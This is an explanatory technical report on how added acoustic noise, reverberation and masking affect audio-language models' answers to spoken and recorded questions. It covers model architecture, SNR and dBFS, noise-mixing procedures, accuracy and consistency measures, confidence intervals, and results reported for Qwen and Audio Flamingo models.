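# How acoustic noise degrades what audio-language models understand from speech

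## What is an audio-language model, and what does it mean to add noise to its input?

An audio-language model is a language model that can take encoded audio, text or both as input and reason over them together. It answers in text or, in some models, in synthetic speech. Voice assistants use these models to respond to spoken requests, and other applications use them to answer written questions about recordings of meetings, songs or street scenes. Most real recordings also contain unwanted sounds, such as a fan, traffic, a second conversation or the echo of the room. To study their effect, researchers usually add noise of a known kind and loudness to a clean recording and compare the model's answers with and without it.

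### From waveform to answer

*A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the architecture as three components in sequence: an audio encoder, a projector and a language model. Nvidia's open model Audio Flamingo 3 is a typical example, and *Audio Flamingo 3* (Goel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives enough figures to follow one question through the whole model. Suppose a user takes two seconds to say "What is the capital of Peru?"

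The microphone records a waveform, a list of numbers that track air pressure over time. At the model's rate of 16,000 samples per second, the question becomes 32,000 numbers. Software converts the waveform into a spectrogram, a grid that shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment. It slides a 25-millisecond window along the waveform in 10-millisecond steps and measures the energy in 128 frequency bands at each step. The bands follow the mel scale, which spaces frequencies roughly as human hearing does. The question's spectrogram has about 200 columns of 128 values each.

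The audio encoder, a neural network, turns this grid into 50 vectors per second of audio, each with 1,280 numbers. A pooling layer merges neighbouring vectors in pairs, so each remaining vector covers about 40 milliseconds of sound and the whole question becomes about 50 vectors. The projector maps these into the embedding space, where the language model represents pieces of text. The same question would take up about seven vectors if it were typed.

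From this point on the language model processes audio and text as one sequence. It generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report*, write the quantity that training maximises as

$$P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \mathrm{Encoder}_\phi(a))$$

where *a* is the audio, *x*<sub>*t*</sub> the next text token, *x*<sub>*<t*</sub> the text so far, and θ and φ the parameters of the language model and the encoder. Nothing in this expression stands for the quality of the recording. The model produces a probability for every possible next token whether the audio vectors carry clear speech or hiss, and the text before that token shapes the probabilities in both cases.

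Projector designs differ. *Audio Flamingo Next* (Ghosh, Goel and colleagues, 2026), the successor to Audio Flamingo 3, uses a small two-layer network. The projector in *Alignment Is All You Need* (2026) also has two layers, and it merges consecutive encoder frames to produce between 6.25 and 12.5 vectors per second. *Where Does the Sound Go?* (2026) uses a four-layer Transformer as its projector.

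The choice of encoder probably matters more for noise, since all the language model's information about the sound passes through it. According to *Where Does the Sound Go?*, most audio-language models default to an encoder trained for speech recognition, typically the one from Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser. The popular open-weight models are therefore closely related. Qwen2-Audio, from Alibaba's Qwen team, starts from the Whisper-large-v3 encoder, and Qwen2.5-Omni adopts Qwen2-Audio's encoder, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025). *MISHAP-Bench* (2026) lists Step-Audio 2 mini as using Qwen2-Audio's encoder too. Audio Flamingo 3 uses a Whisper encoder that Nvidia trained further on captions of speech, sound and music. Three of these four models also build on a Qwen2.5 language model. If all four fail in the same way under noise, that is weaker evidence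 about audio-language models in general than the same failure in four unrelated models would be.

Newer Qwen models no longer belong to this family. Qwen3-Omni's developers trained its encoder from scratch on roughly 20 million hours of audio, according to *Assessing Factual Music Comprehension in Large Audio Language Models* (2025), and it outputs 12.5 vectors per second. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) reports 40 million hours and 6.25 vectors per second for the next version. That is one vector every 160 milliseconds, a little shorter than a spoken syllable.

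Noise is added to the waveform at the start of this path, so the encoder receives speech and noise as a single mixture and has to produce useful vectors from it. The noise affects some parts of the spectrogram more than others. Where speech is 20 decibels stronger than the noise, the noise raises the measured energy by less than a tenth of a decibel on average, but where speech is 20 decibels weaker, the measured energy comes almost entirely from the noise. A loud vowel can therefore remain clear while the noise masks the quiet consonants on either side of it.

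### The alternative: transcribe first

An older way to build a voice assistant is a pipeline, in which a speech recogniser transcribes the user's words and a text-only language model answers the transcript. The usual objections, given in *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024), are that transcription discards information and that running two systems in turn is less efficient. The language model never receives the speaker's tone of voice, the speaker's identity or background sounds such as a dog barking. An audio-language model is an end-to-end system, so it can in principle use all of these.

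Noise makes the comparison between pipelines and end-to-end models less one-sided. A pipeline's recogniser has to choose specific words, so if it writes "Beirut" for "Peru", the language model receives the wrong question with no sign that the audio was unclear. But the transcript also removes the noise, along with the tone of voice, and gives the language model the kind of input it was trained on. A pipeline is also easier to diagnose, because an experimenter can count the errors in the transcript and separate recognition failures from reasoning failures. With an end-to-end model, the experimenter has only the final answer unless they look inside the network.

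### What the noise covers

Experiments with noisy audio fall into three settings, and the same noise means something different in each.

- **Spoken question.** The user's request is itself in the audio. Noise covers the task, and sometimes the answer options too.
- **Text question about a recording.** The prompt asks in writing what language a speaker uses, or why a conversation turned sour. Noise covers the evidence but leaves the question and the options intact.
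- **Text question with irrelevant audio.** The prompt holds everything needed, for instance a typed arithmetic problem, and the clip that comes with it has no bearing on the answer. Noise covers nothing of use, so any change in the answer comes from the mere presence of sound.

Chu and colleagues trained Qwen2-Audio for two modes, voice chat and audio analysis. These roughly match the spoken question and the text question about a recording, though audio analysis also accepts spoken instructions. Whether a sound counts as noise depends on the request. In one of their examples, a clip opens with typing on a keyboard, and then a voice asks what the sound is. If the voice had asked for a weather forecast instead, the typing would be background noise.

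Wrong answers also need to be interpreted differently in each setting. With a written question and four written options, a model that extracts nothing from the audio still scores about 25% by chance, and more if the wording makes the correct option easier to guess. With spoken questions, a model can fail even on clean speech. Chen and colleagues gave several assistants the same four-option exam questions as text and as clean synthetic speech. VITA, an open end-to-end model, scored 64.5% on text and 25.7% on speech, and another model, DiVA, scored 63.3% and 25.8%. Because both were already at chance level on clean speech, noise could hardly have lowered their scores further, and a flat accuracy curve from either model on that test would not show whether it is robust to noise.

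### Decibels, SNR and dBFS

A decibel (dB) expresses the ratio of two powers on a logarithmic scale:

$$L = 10 \log_{10}\frac{P_1}{P_2}$$

A difference of 10 decibels is a factor of 10 in power, 20 decibels is a factor of 100, and 3 decibels is a factor of about 2. In digital audio, the power of a stretch of sound is the average of its squared sample values.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) applies this to speech and noise:

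$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

At 0 dB, the speech and the noise have equal power. At negative values, the noise is stronger. At −20 dB, it has a hundred times the power of the speech and ten times its amplitude. If a test recording contains music or an animal call instead of speech, the formula uses the power of that recording. In *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested five levels from 20 dB down to −20 dB, and they describe the audio at −20 dB as nearly indistinguishable from pure noise. The SNR is normally an average over a clip. Within the clip, the ratio rises on stressed vowels and drops sharply in pauses.

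Some experimenters report the level of the noise alone, in decibels relative to full scale (dBFS):

$$L_{\mathrm{FS}} = 20 \log_{10}\frac{A}{A_{\max}}$$

Here *A* is the amplitude of the sound, usually its root-mean-square value, and *A*<sub>max</sub> is the largest amplitude that the digital format can hold. The factor is 20 rather than 10 because power grows with the square of amplitude. The loudest possible value is 0 dBFS, and everything quieter is negative. A noise level in dBFS can't be converted to an SNR without the level of the speech. For example, noise at −30 dBFS gives an SNR of 10 dB if the speech is at −20 dBFS, but −10 dB if the speech is at −40 dBFS.

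### Kinds of corruption

Several kinds of corruption add a second sound to the speech, sample by sample, so the model receives *y* = *s* + *n*, where *s* is the speech and *n* is the noise. Experimenters scale *n* to reach the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) they want.

White Gaussian noise is random hiss with equal average power at all frequencies and samples that follow a normal distribution. Any computer can generate it, which makes experiments easy to repeat, but few everyday places sound like it. Recorded environmental sound, such as traffic, a kitchen or a crowd at a station, is closer to the noise found in ordinary use. Its energy is concentrated at some frequencies and varies over time, so speech may still be audible at the times and frequencies where the noise is weak.

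Competing voices occupy the same frequencies as the speech of interest. When many people talk at once, they produce babble, in which no single word stands out. But a single competing voice is intelligible and can carry content of its own. In an adversarial test, Mousavi and colleagues inserted a synthetic voice that repeated a wrong answer, at a power comparable to or below that of the original recording.

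Reverberation adds delayed, fainter copies of the speech itself, reflected from the walls, rather than sound from another source. These copies smear each syllable over the next. Researchers describe a room by its RT60, the time a sound takes to decay by 60 dB after its source stops. Mousavi, Ivry and colleagues (2026) used an RT60 of one second in *AnchorPrompt*, long enough for the tail of one word to overlap with the next several words.

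Masking removes sound instead of adding it. In tests of audio-language models, the word means setting stretches of the recording to silence, though in hearing research it means that one sound hides another. The *AnchorPrompt* experiments silence randomly chosen 100-millisecond chunks until 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the recording is silent. Chen and colleagues dropped random parts of the speech signal to imitate packet loss, which similarly removes bits of speech on a bad phone line. They also simulated distance from the microphone by filtering out high frequencies, and overloaded microphones by cutting off the peaks of the waveform.

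SNR is a natural scale only for added sounds. Researchers measure reverberation by its decay time and masking by a percentage. These scales have no common unit, so they can compare 60% masking with white noise at 0 dB, for example, only by how each affects a model's answers.

### The recurring question sets

Most of the test material comes from a few question sets. The first three below pair text questions with recordings, and the last two began as text-only tests.

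- **MMAU** tests expert-level understanding of speech, environmental sound and music. Its commonly used "test-mini" part has about 1,000 clips with questions and answers written by people.
- **MMAR** has about 1,000 questions on clips from real-world videos, many of which mix speech, music and background sound and call for several steps of reasoning.
- **SAKURA** asks about four attributes of a recording: the animal, the speaker's emotion, the speaker's gender, and the language. Some questions need only the attribute itself, and others need a further step of reasoning from it.
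- **Spoken GSM8K** consists of school-level mathematical word problems that a text-to-speech system reads aloud.
- **Spoken MMLU** does the same with multiple-choice exam questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects.

In the faithfulness study, Mousavi and colleagues report 500 SAKURA questions per attribute, while *AnchorPrompt* counts 4,000 questions over 2,000 recordings. These counts are consistent if each attribute has 500 recordings with two questions each.

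MMAU, MMAR and SAKURA test more than the comprehension of words. Some of their questions, such as identifying a speaker's gender or recognising a barking dog, can be answered without making out any words, so a model's score on them may drop little in noise that would make a transcript unusable. Answering the spoken exam questions depends much more directly on understanding the words.

Converting a written test to speech also changes the test. *VoiceBench* adapts MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, using GPT-4o to rewrite symbols as pronounceable text and a Google system to read the result aloud. It cuts each question to four options to keep the audio short, and it leaves out mathematics and computer science. The resulting 3,074 questions average nearly 24 seconds each, so a model has to extract far more from the audio than it would from a brief voice command.

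### From speech recognition to voice assistants

Noise was a problem for speech technology long before language models took audio as input. In 1984, Ephraim and Malah published a widely used method for removing noise from recordings. Researchers first studied robustness to noise in speech recognition, where they compare the transcript with what the speaker said and count the wrong words. A voice assistant needs a different test, because a wrong word may have no effect on the answer or change it completely.

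*VoiceBench*, by Chen and colleagues from the National University of Singapore, was an early attempt to test voice assistants built on language models under noise. *VoiceAssistant-Eval* (2025) counts it among the first comprehensive benchmarks for such assistants. *VoiceBench* varied white noise, babble, reverberation, packet loss, distance and distortion, and judged the content of the text responses. Models with a Whisper encoder were about equally robust. VITA, which uses its own encoder, did much worse, and a simple pipeline of Whisper and Llama 3.1 did best.

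The team's suggestion that transcription implicitly filters out noise is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate that effect. One of the end-to-end models, LLaMA-Omni, uses the same Whisper encoder and base language model as the pipeline, so neither part can explain the gap between the two. Yet LLaMA-Omni was already far behind on the benchmark's ordinary spoken questions, scoring 37.5 overall against the pipeline's 79.1. It also scored lower on typed questions, 74.3 against 81.4, which suggests that its additional training hurt its performance in a way unrelated to acoustics.

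The same work gives a reason to distrust tests on clean synthetic speech. On a scale from 1 to 5, VITA scored 2.15 on questions that volunteers had recorded on their own devices and 3.21 on synthetic readings of the same questions. The pipeline's scores differed much less, at 4.04 and 4.22. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to noisier recordings, although volunteers and a speech synthesiser also differ in accent and hesitation. Isolating the effect of noise requires adding controlled amounts of it to speech that otherwise stays the same.

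## How is the damage from noise measured?

Experimenters differ in how they set the noise level and what they count as damage, so a reported drop in accuracy means little without those details.

### Mixing noise at a chosen SNR

The usual procedure scales the noise to match the speech, using root-mean-square (RMS) levels. An RMS level is the square root of the average squared sample value. The levels below are fractions of full scale.

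1. Measure the RMS level of the clean speech.
2. Take a stretch of noise as long as the recording and measure its RMS level.
3. Multiply the noise by whatever constant brings its RMS level to

$$\mathrm{RMS}_{\text{noise}} = \mathrm{RMS}_{\text{speech}} \times 10^{-\mathrm{SNR}/20}$$

4. Add the scaled noise to the speech, sample by sample.
5. Check whether any sample of the mix exceeds full scale, and if so, turn the whole mix down.

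The formula is the definition of SNR solved for the noise level. *NOPE-HYPE* (2026), which describes a simulator of noisy surroundings for speech recognition, derives it by writing the SNR as 20 log<sub>10</sub> of the speech level over the noise level, dividing by 20, raising 10 to the power of both sides and rearranging. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same formula in *SQuTR* to build a noisy test of spoken search queries. The function *torchaudio.functional.add_noise* in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, computes the same result from energies instead of RMS levels.

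For speech with an RMS level of 0.10, white Gaussian noise has to have these levels:

| SNR | Noise RMS | Noise in dBFS | Noise samples beyond full scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 0.032 | −30 | none |
| 0 dB | 0.10 | −20 | none |
| −10 dB | 0.32 | −10 | about 1 in 600 |
| −20 dB | 1.0 | 0 | about 1 in 3 |

When a sample exceeds the audio format's limit, software sets it to that limit. This clipping distorts both the speech and the noise, and can reduce accuracy further in a way the SNR doesn't measure. At an SNR of −10 dB, it affects only about 25 of the usual 16,000 samples per second. At −20 dB, the mix is unusable unless the experimenter lowers its volume.

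Turning the mix down makes the speech quieter but leaves the SNR unchanged, because speech and noise shrink by the same factor. Over a ten-second clip, white noise peaks at roughly 4.5 times its RMS level, so the −20 dB mix has to be turned down by about that factor to avoid clipping, which lowers the speech from 0.10 to 0.022. The experimenter can turn the clean recording down equally to keep loudness out of the comparison. *The INTERSPEECH 2020 Deep Noise Suppression Challenge* (2020), which supplied data for training noise-removal systems, separates loudness from SNR in another way, by setting every finished mix to a random overall level between −35 and −15 dBFS, whatever its SNR.

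### Fixed amplitude and fixed SNR

A simpler procedure adds noise of the same amplitude to every recording, but the difficulty then varies with the loudness of the speech. Noise at an RMS level of 0.01 gives an SNR of 20 dB against speech at 0.10, but only 6 dB against speech at 0.02, which might come from someone further from the microphone. An accuracy score over a mixed set of recordings therefore averages over many SNRs, and the quiet recordings may account for most of the loss. This procedure does resemble a real room, where a fan makes the same noise however softly someone speaks, but its results are hard to compare with those of other studies.

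Without speech, SNR has no meaning, so dBFS is the right scale for the noise level. *When Silence Matters* (Li, Lin and Lee, 2025) pairs written questions with five seconds of noise at −40 dBFS. *BEANS-Next and ROOTS* (2026), which tests models on animal sounds, replaces whole recordings with noise at −20 dBFS.

The damage noise does at a given signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) also depends on how the words are spoken and which words they are. *Enhancing Speaker Verification with Whispered Speech via Post-Processing* (2026) reports that, at the same SNR, noise generally harms voice identification more for whispers than for normal speech. *Exploring the Potential of Lexical Paraphrases for Mitigating Noise-Induced Comprehension Errors* (2021) found that people listening in babble recognised predictable words more easily at SNRs of 5 and 0 dB. At −5 dB, predictability no longer helped significantly,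 possibly because listeners couldn't make out enough of the context to use it.

### Pauses and the measurement window

Some experimenters calculate the SNR using the average power of the whole recording, and others use only the parts with speech. In a ten-second recording with six seconds of speech and four seconds of silence, the average power of the whole clip is 60% of the power of the speech alone, a difference of 2.2 dB. For the same reported SNR, someone who measures the whole clip will therefore add noise that is 2.2 dB weaker than someone who measures only the speech. If the recording held just one second of speech, the gap would be 10 dB.

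*Single-Microphone Speech Enhancement and Separation Using Deep Learning* (2018) calls it crucial to leave out the silence at the start and end for this reason. *SQuTR* also trims this silence. *SURE-Tagger* (2026) sums the power of both speech and background only over the intervals in which someone is speaking. PyTorch's function uses the whole waveform it receives, so a script that calls it without trimming produces the milder mix. The International Telecommunication Union's recommendation *Objective measurement of active speech level* (2026) describes a reference method for measuring the speech level so that different methods agree.

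When noise has gaps, the average SNR understates how loud the noise is while it lasts. In a ten-second clip of continuous speech whose only noise is a 0.2-second door slam, an average SNR of 0 dB means the slam is 17 dB stronger than the speech. The Deep Noise Suppression Challenge avoids such extremes by computing the SNR only from segments where speech and noise are both active.

Some experimenters also filter the speech and the noise before measuring them. *Spoofing detection under noisy conditions* (2016) uses A-weighting, a filter that reduces bass to imitate the ear's low sensitivity to it. Car noise is mostly bass, so it has more raw energy than other noises at the same stated SNR.

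A few papers use the term SNR in a nonstandard way. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), which studies whether audio-language models give in to user pressure, reports SNRs of 50, 100 and 200. It defines SNR as speech over noise, but its noisiest setting is 200, where the noise is double the volume of the speech. If its overlay levels of −10, 0 and +10 dB are relative to the speech, the three settings correspond to conventional SNRs of 10, 0 and −10 dB.

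Two experiments with the same stated SNR can easily differ by 2 or 3 dB in their actual SNR, which can explain small disagreements between their results.

### Accuracy and the size of a drop

The outcome measures are easiest to compare on one example. Suppose a model answers 640 four-option questions, the size of the MMAU test set in the *AnchorPrompt* experiments, with these invented results:

| | Correct with noise | Wrong with noise |
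|---|---|---|
| **Correct on clean audio** | 426 | 41 |
| **Wrong on clean audio** | 22 | 151 |

Of the 151 questions that the model gets wrong both times, suppose that it switches from one wrong option to another on 37.

Accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, is 73.0% on clean audio (467 of 640) and 70.0% with noise (448 of 640). The absolute drop is 3.0 percentage points. Dividing that by the clean accuracy gives a relative drop of 4.1%. The drop can also be measured against chance. Guessing would score about 25%, so clean accuracy is 48 points above chance, and noise removes 6.2% of that margin.

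The choice of measure can make the same result look mild or severe. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) tested Google's Gemini on SST-2, a task of classifying sentences as positive or negative. Gemini's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 80.2% in babble at 0 dB, an absolute drop of 10.2 points and a relative drop of 11%. But chance on a two-way task is 50%, so Gemini lost about a quarter of its margin over guessing, and its error rate about doubled. Reporting both accuracies and the chance level lets readers calculate any of these measures.

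### Changed answers

Accuracy conceals changes that cancel out. In the example, noise turned 41 correct answers wrong and 22 wrong answers correct, and the accuracy figures show only the net loss of 19. Li, Lin and Lee count both directions in the influence rate:

$$\text{Influence rate} = \frac{n_{\text{correct}\to\text{wrong}} + n_{\text{wrong}\to\text{correct}}}{N}$$

Here it is 63 out of 640, or 9.8%. The two measures can give very different results. When Li, Lin and Lee added a silent clip to written arithmetic problems, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B stayed at 79.15%, although about one answer in ten changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

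The influence rate also has limitations. It doesn't distinguish improvement from deterioration, so a model that improves on 10% of questions gets the same rate as one that deteriorates on 10%. It leaves out the 37 switches from one wrong option to another, which are a sign of instability too.

Clean-answer consistency does include them. *AnchorPrompt* (Mousavi et al.) defines it as the share of questions on which the model selects the same option with and without the corruption, counting a refusal as another option. In the example, the model changes its answer on 41 + 22 + 37 = 100 of the 640 questions, so its consistency is 540/640, or 84.4%.

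This calculation doesn't use the correct answer, and 114 of the 540 consistent answers are wrong both times. Mousavi and colleagues point out that a model can be consistently wrong and that a system that always refuses would have perfect consistency, so they report accuracy as well. *SEE* (2026), which proposes a way to quantify noise inside a model, scores how far the noisy output deviates from the clean one instead of its accuracy. Mousavi and colleagues also compared noisy answers with clean ones in their earlier faithfulness study, but described the resulting curves as accuracy trends. Readers who take such a curve for the share of correct answers will usually overestimate the model.

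When each question has more than two versions, agreement can be averaged over every pair of versions, as López, Kesiraju and Luque (2025) do in *Robustness Assessment of Large Audio Language Models in Multiple-choice Evaluation*. They also report a correctness rate, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers every version correctly. They applied both measures to rewordings of the text, but the measures would also suit versions that differ in their noise sample.

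### Word error rate

For transcripts the standard measure is the word error rate (WER):

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

*S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and *N* is the number of words in the reference transcript. Insertions can push the word error rate above 100%.

Word error rate (WER) gives every word the same weight, whether or not the answer depends on it. In *SQuTR*, the WER of Whisper-large-v3 on English queries more than doubled, from 3.33% on clean speech to 7.75% at 0 dB. But when BM25, a search method that matches keywords, used the transcripts as queries, its ranking score fell only about 6%, from 0.359 to 0.337. Most of the additional errors evidently did little harm to the search.

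The total also mixes failures with different causes. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) split it by error type and found that several dictation systems left out 26–32% of whispered words. One of them, a Qwen recogniser, received only the audio that a separate detector classified as speech. Relaxing the detector's settings cut the share of missing words from 32.2% to 5.7%, so the detector had caused most of the omissions.

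Measuring word error rate (WER) for an audio-language model requires an extra request for a transcript. WER can help locate a failure, but a model that transcribes a noisy question correctly may still answer it incorrectly.

### Answer rate

The answer rate is the share of questions on which a model picks an option instead of saying that it cannot tell. It is most useful when the recording no longer contains the evidence needed to answer. In total silence, any option the model picks is a guess about the audio, even if it looks sensible. At −20 dB, it is less certain that the model is guessing, because Mousavi and colleagues consider a correct answer very unlikely but not always impossible.

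A low answer rate is good only if the model still answers when the audio is clear, so the same team also reports refusals on clean recordings. These refusals also lower accuracy, because *AnchorPrompt* counts each one as an error. On clean audio, Qwen2.5-Omni refused to answer 16.2% of the SAKURA questions. Its accuracy was 65.9% on all questions but about 79% on those it answered. If noise makes a model refuse more often, its accuracy falls even when the answers it gives are no worse.

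### Controls

Chance accuracy depends on the number of answer options, which can vary within a question set. López and colleagues found that 17.1% of the MMAR questions have only two options. If the rest have four, random guessing would score about 29%. Their own random-choice baseline scored 33.0%, while Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, put chance on the same set at 25%.

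Foo and colleagues measure how well models can answer from the question's wording alone by testing the audio-language model without audio, along with the text-only language model it was built from. They define the text-prior rate as accuracy without audio divided by accuracy with it. On MMAU, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 74.8% with audio and 48.7% without, so the audio added about 26 points. If noise lowered the score by 13 points, it would erase half of that gain.

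The no-audio test should leave the recording out rather than replace it with silence, because silence can itself change the answers. Results also depend on whether the prompt mentions that the recording is missing. In the BEANS-Next tests, three text-only models gave a valid answer to more than 99% of one group of multiple-choice questions when the prompt included a notice that there was no audio, but to fewer than 6% without it. A near-zero score without the notice reflects refusals and unusable replies, not an inability to guess.

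In the noise-only condition, the model receives noise of the same length as the recording and none of the original audio. This separates the effect of losing the speech from the effect of adding noise. If a model scores no better on speech mixed with noise at −20 dB than on noise alone, the speech is no longer contributing to its score.

Two stretches of café noise with the same RMS level can mask different words, so a test result can depend on which stretch is used. Repeating the test with several noise samples shows how large this effect is. *Whisper-Flamingo* (2024), which combines speech recognition with video of the speaker's lips, acknowledges that some differences between its methods may come from the random seed, which determined the noise files used in each test.

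The questions should stay the same at every noise level. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (2025), for example, tests each sentence at all 29 SNRs from 10 dB down to −18 dB. If each level had its own sentences, a drop in performance could mean that some sentences were harder. The wording and the order of the options should stay fixed too. When López and colleagues tried all 24 orders of the options on MMAU without changing the recordings, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni ranged from 65.3% to 70.6%, a larger spread than many reported effects of noise.

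A model that chooses its words partly at random can give different answers to the same recording. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing model results, warns that two tests of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Running the clean condition twice gives a baseline rate of change to compare with the rate under noise. Most experiments on noise avoid the problem by using greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token.

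Having people answer the same questions from the same mixes of speech and noise would help show whether a model's wrong answer at −10 dB is a failure of the model or whether the words are inaudible to anyone. People make mistakes even on ordinary recordings. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), which introduced Whisper, compared the model with five transcription services on 25 recordings, and the purely human transcripts were only a fraction of a percentage point better than Whisper's. *SQuTR* had ten annotators check its audio for naturalness and correct noise conditions, but this provides no human score to compare with a model's.

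### How certain is a 3-point drop?

The 640 questions are a sample of all the questions that the experimenters could have asked, and another sample would give a somewhat different drop. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard calculation. For an accuracy *p* on *n* questions, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With the numbers of the example, this is 1.75 points for the clean accuracy of 73% and 1.81 points for the noisy accuracy of 70%. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of their difference would be

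$$\sqrt{1.75^2 + 1.81^2} \approx 2.5 \text{ points}$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 4.9 points, to either side of the estimate. It runs from roughly −2 to 8 points, so the data would be compatible with no damage.

But the model answered the same questions both times, and a paired analysis uses this. Score each question 1 if it went from correct to wrong, −1 if it went from wrong to correct, and 0 if its correctness did not change. The average of these scores is the drop *d*, and the average of their squares is the influence rate. The standard error of the drop is then, to a close approximation,

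$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{influence rate} - d^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.098 - 0.0009}{640}} \approx 1.2 \text{ points}$$

With pairing, the interval narrows to 3.0 ± 2.4 points and no longer includes zero. Pairing helps because most of the uncertainty in each accuracy comes from the mix of easy and hard questions, which is the same in both conditions and cancels when the accuracies are subtracted. Without pairing, the same precision would require about four times as many questions.

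The interval narrows more when fewer answers flip. If the correctness of 20% of the questions had changed instead of 9.8%, the same 3-point drop would have a margin of 3.5 points, and the interval would include zero. For a 3-point drop in this sample, the interval excludes zero only if the influence rate is below about 15%. Readers can't calculate the narrower interval if a paper gives only two accuracies, without the influence rate or the answers to individual questions.

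Both calculations assume that the questions are independent. SAKURA appears to have two questions for each recording, and if noise covers the sound needed to answer them, both may fail together. For such cases, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat related questions as a group. On one reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard errors were three times as large as the ordinary ones. Several noise samples for one question also form a group, so testing 640 questions with five samples each is not equivalent to testing 3,200 independent questions.

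## How far does accuracy fall as the noise gets louder?

In white noise, most models tested so far lose only a few points of accuracy when the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is about 10 dB or higher. Steep losses begin somewhere below 5 dB. At 0 dB, losses range from under 4 points to more than 30, depending partly on the model and partly on the kind of question, especially whether the model can guess from a list of answers.

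### White noise from 20 dB to −20 dB

The faithfulness study by Mousavi and colleagues tested the widest range of noise levels. They added white Gaussian noise to each recording at signal-to-noise ratios of 20, 10, 0, −10 and −20 dB, and tested Qwen2.5-Omni and the "Think" variant of Audio Flamingo 3, which writes out its reasoning. Both models answered questions from SAKURA, MMAU and MMAR and were prompted to reason step by step before choosing an answer. They report that both models maintained their performance down to 0 dB, with severe losses below that. But their curves show how often a model repeats the answer it gave for the clean recording, whether or not that answer was correct, so they look flatter than accuracy curves would.

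The same experiment included a second measure that detects changes at lower noise levels. A separate language model, Mistral Small, rated how closely each model's reasoning about the noisy recording agreed with its reasoning about the clean one, from 1 (contradictory) to 5 (identical in meaning). At 20 dB, the average ratings were already between 3.76 and 4.67, depending on the model and the question set. Some of that shortfall from 5 may have nothing to do with hearing, since small changes to an input often make a language model word its reasoning differently. At −20 dB, the ratings were between 2.27 and 3.57.

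How far ratings fell between these two levels depended on the task. Qwen2.5-Omni's rating dropped from 4.67 to 2.27 on identifying a speaker's language, but only from 4.33 to 3.22 on MMAU. Audio Flamingo 3 dropped from 4.27 to 2.54 on language and from 3.76 to 3.17 on the speaker's gender. Telling languages apart requires fairly fine detail in the speech sounds, while gender can often be judged from pitch, which is harder for noise to mask. That would explain why ratings fell further on language than on gender, though the experiment doesn't test it.

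### Does accuracy hold to 0 dB?

*AnchorPrompt*, a later paper from the same group, reports accuracy. As a baseline for a method of making models more robust, Mousavi and colleagues tested three unmodified models on clean and noisy recordings, using a fixed multiple-choice prompt and greedy decoding. They pooled the results at 10 dB and 0 dB into a single score. The losses and the shares of changed answers below are calculated from their figures.

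| Model | Question set | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy at 10 and 0 dB, pooled (%) | Loss (points) | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | SAKURA | 65.9 | 58.8 | 7.1 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | MMAU | 73.4 | 67.8 | 5.6 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | MMAR | 54.2 | 46.2 | 8.0 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni | SAKURA | 73.0 | 68.9 | 4.1 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni | MMAU | 74.8 | 67.2 | 7.6 | 18.4 |
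| Qwen3-Omni | MMAR | 62.0 | 50.2 | 11.8 | 27.6 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | SAKURA | 68.2 | 61.4 | 6.8 | 22.2 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | MMAU | 75.5 | 73.6 | 1.9 | 12.6 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | MMAR | 57.8 | 53.8 | 4.0 | 17.4 |

The pooled figure averages the losses at 0 dB and 10 dB, so it gives only a range for the loss at 0 dB. That loss equals the pooled figure if both levels did equal harm, and twice the pooled figure if 10 dB did none. For Qwen3-Omni on MMAR, the loss at 0 dB was therefore between 11.8 and 23.6 points, and for Audio Flamingo 3 on MMAU it was between 1.9 and 3.8. These ranges assume only that 0 dB is at least as harmful as 10 dB and that 10 dB doesn't improve accuracy.

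Most of these losses are too large to be accidents of which questions happened to be in the test. A question can't go from right to wrong, or back, unless the selected answer changes, so the last column is an upper limit on the influence rate. Putting it into the paired formula from the previous section gives a margin of error that is, if anything, too wide. For Audio Flamingo 3 on MMAU, the loss is 1.9 ± 2.7 points, which is compatible with no loss. The interval excludes zero in the other eight rows. Even the closest of them, Audio Flamingo 3 on MMAR, comes out at 4.0 ± 3.2. (This covers the choice of questions. It doesn't cover the choice of noise sample.)

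The results support the claim that accuracy "holds to 0 dB" for one model on one question set, but clearly contradict it for Qwen3-Omni on MMAR. If guessing scores about 29% there, the noise removed over a third of that model's margin above chance, averaged over one level that most people would call mild and one that they would call loud. The phrase is defensible as a description of where accuracy starts to fall most steeply, but for most of the pairs tested, noise does harm before it is as loud as the speech. The *AnchorPrompt* paper itself describes the earlier sweep as evidence that performance drops significantly with noise even when the answer remains audible.

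The two experiments also differ in ways that could affect the results. The sweep used the reasoning variant of Audio Flamingo 3 and asked for step-by-step reasoning, whereas *AnchorPrompt* used the standard model with a fixed multiple-choice prompt. The sweep didn't include Qwen3-Omni, which had the largest single drop in accuracy.

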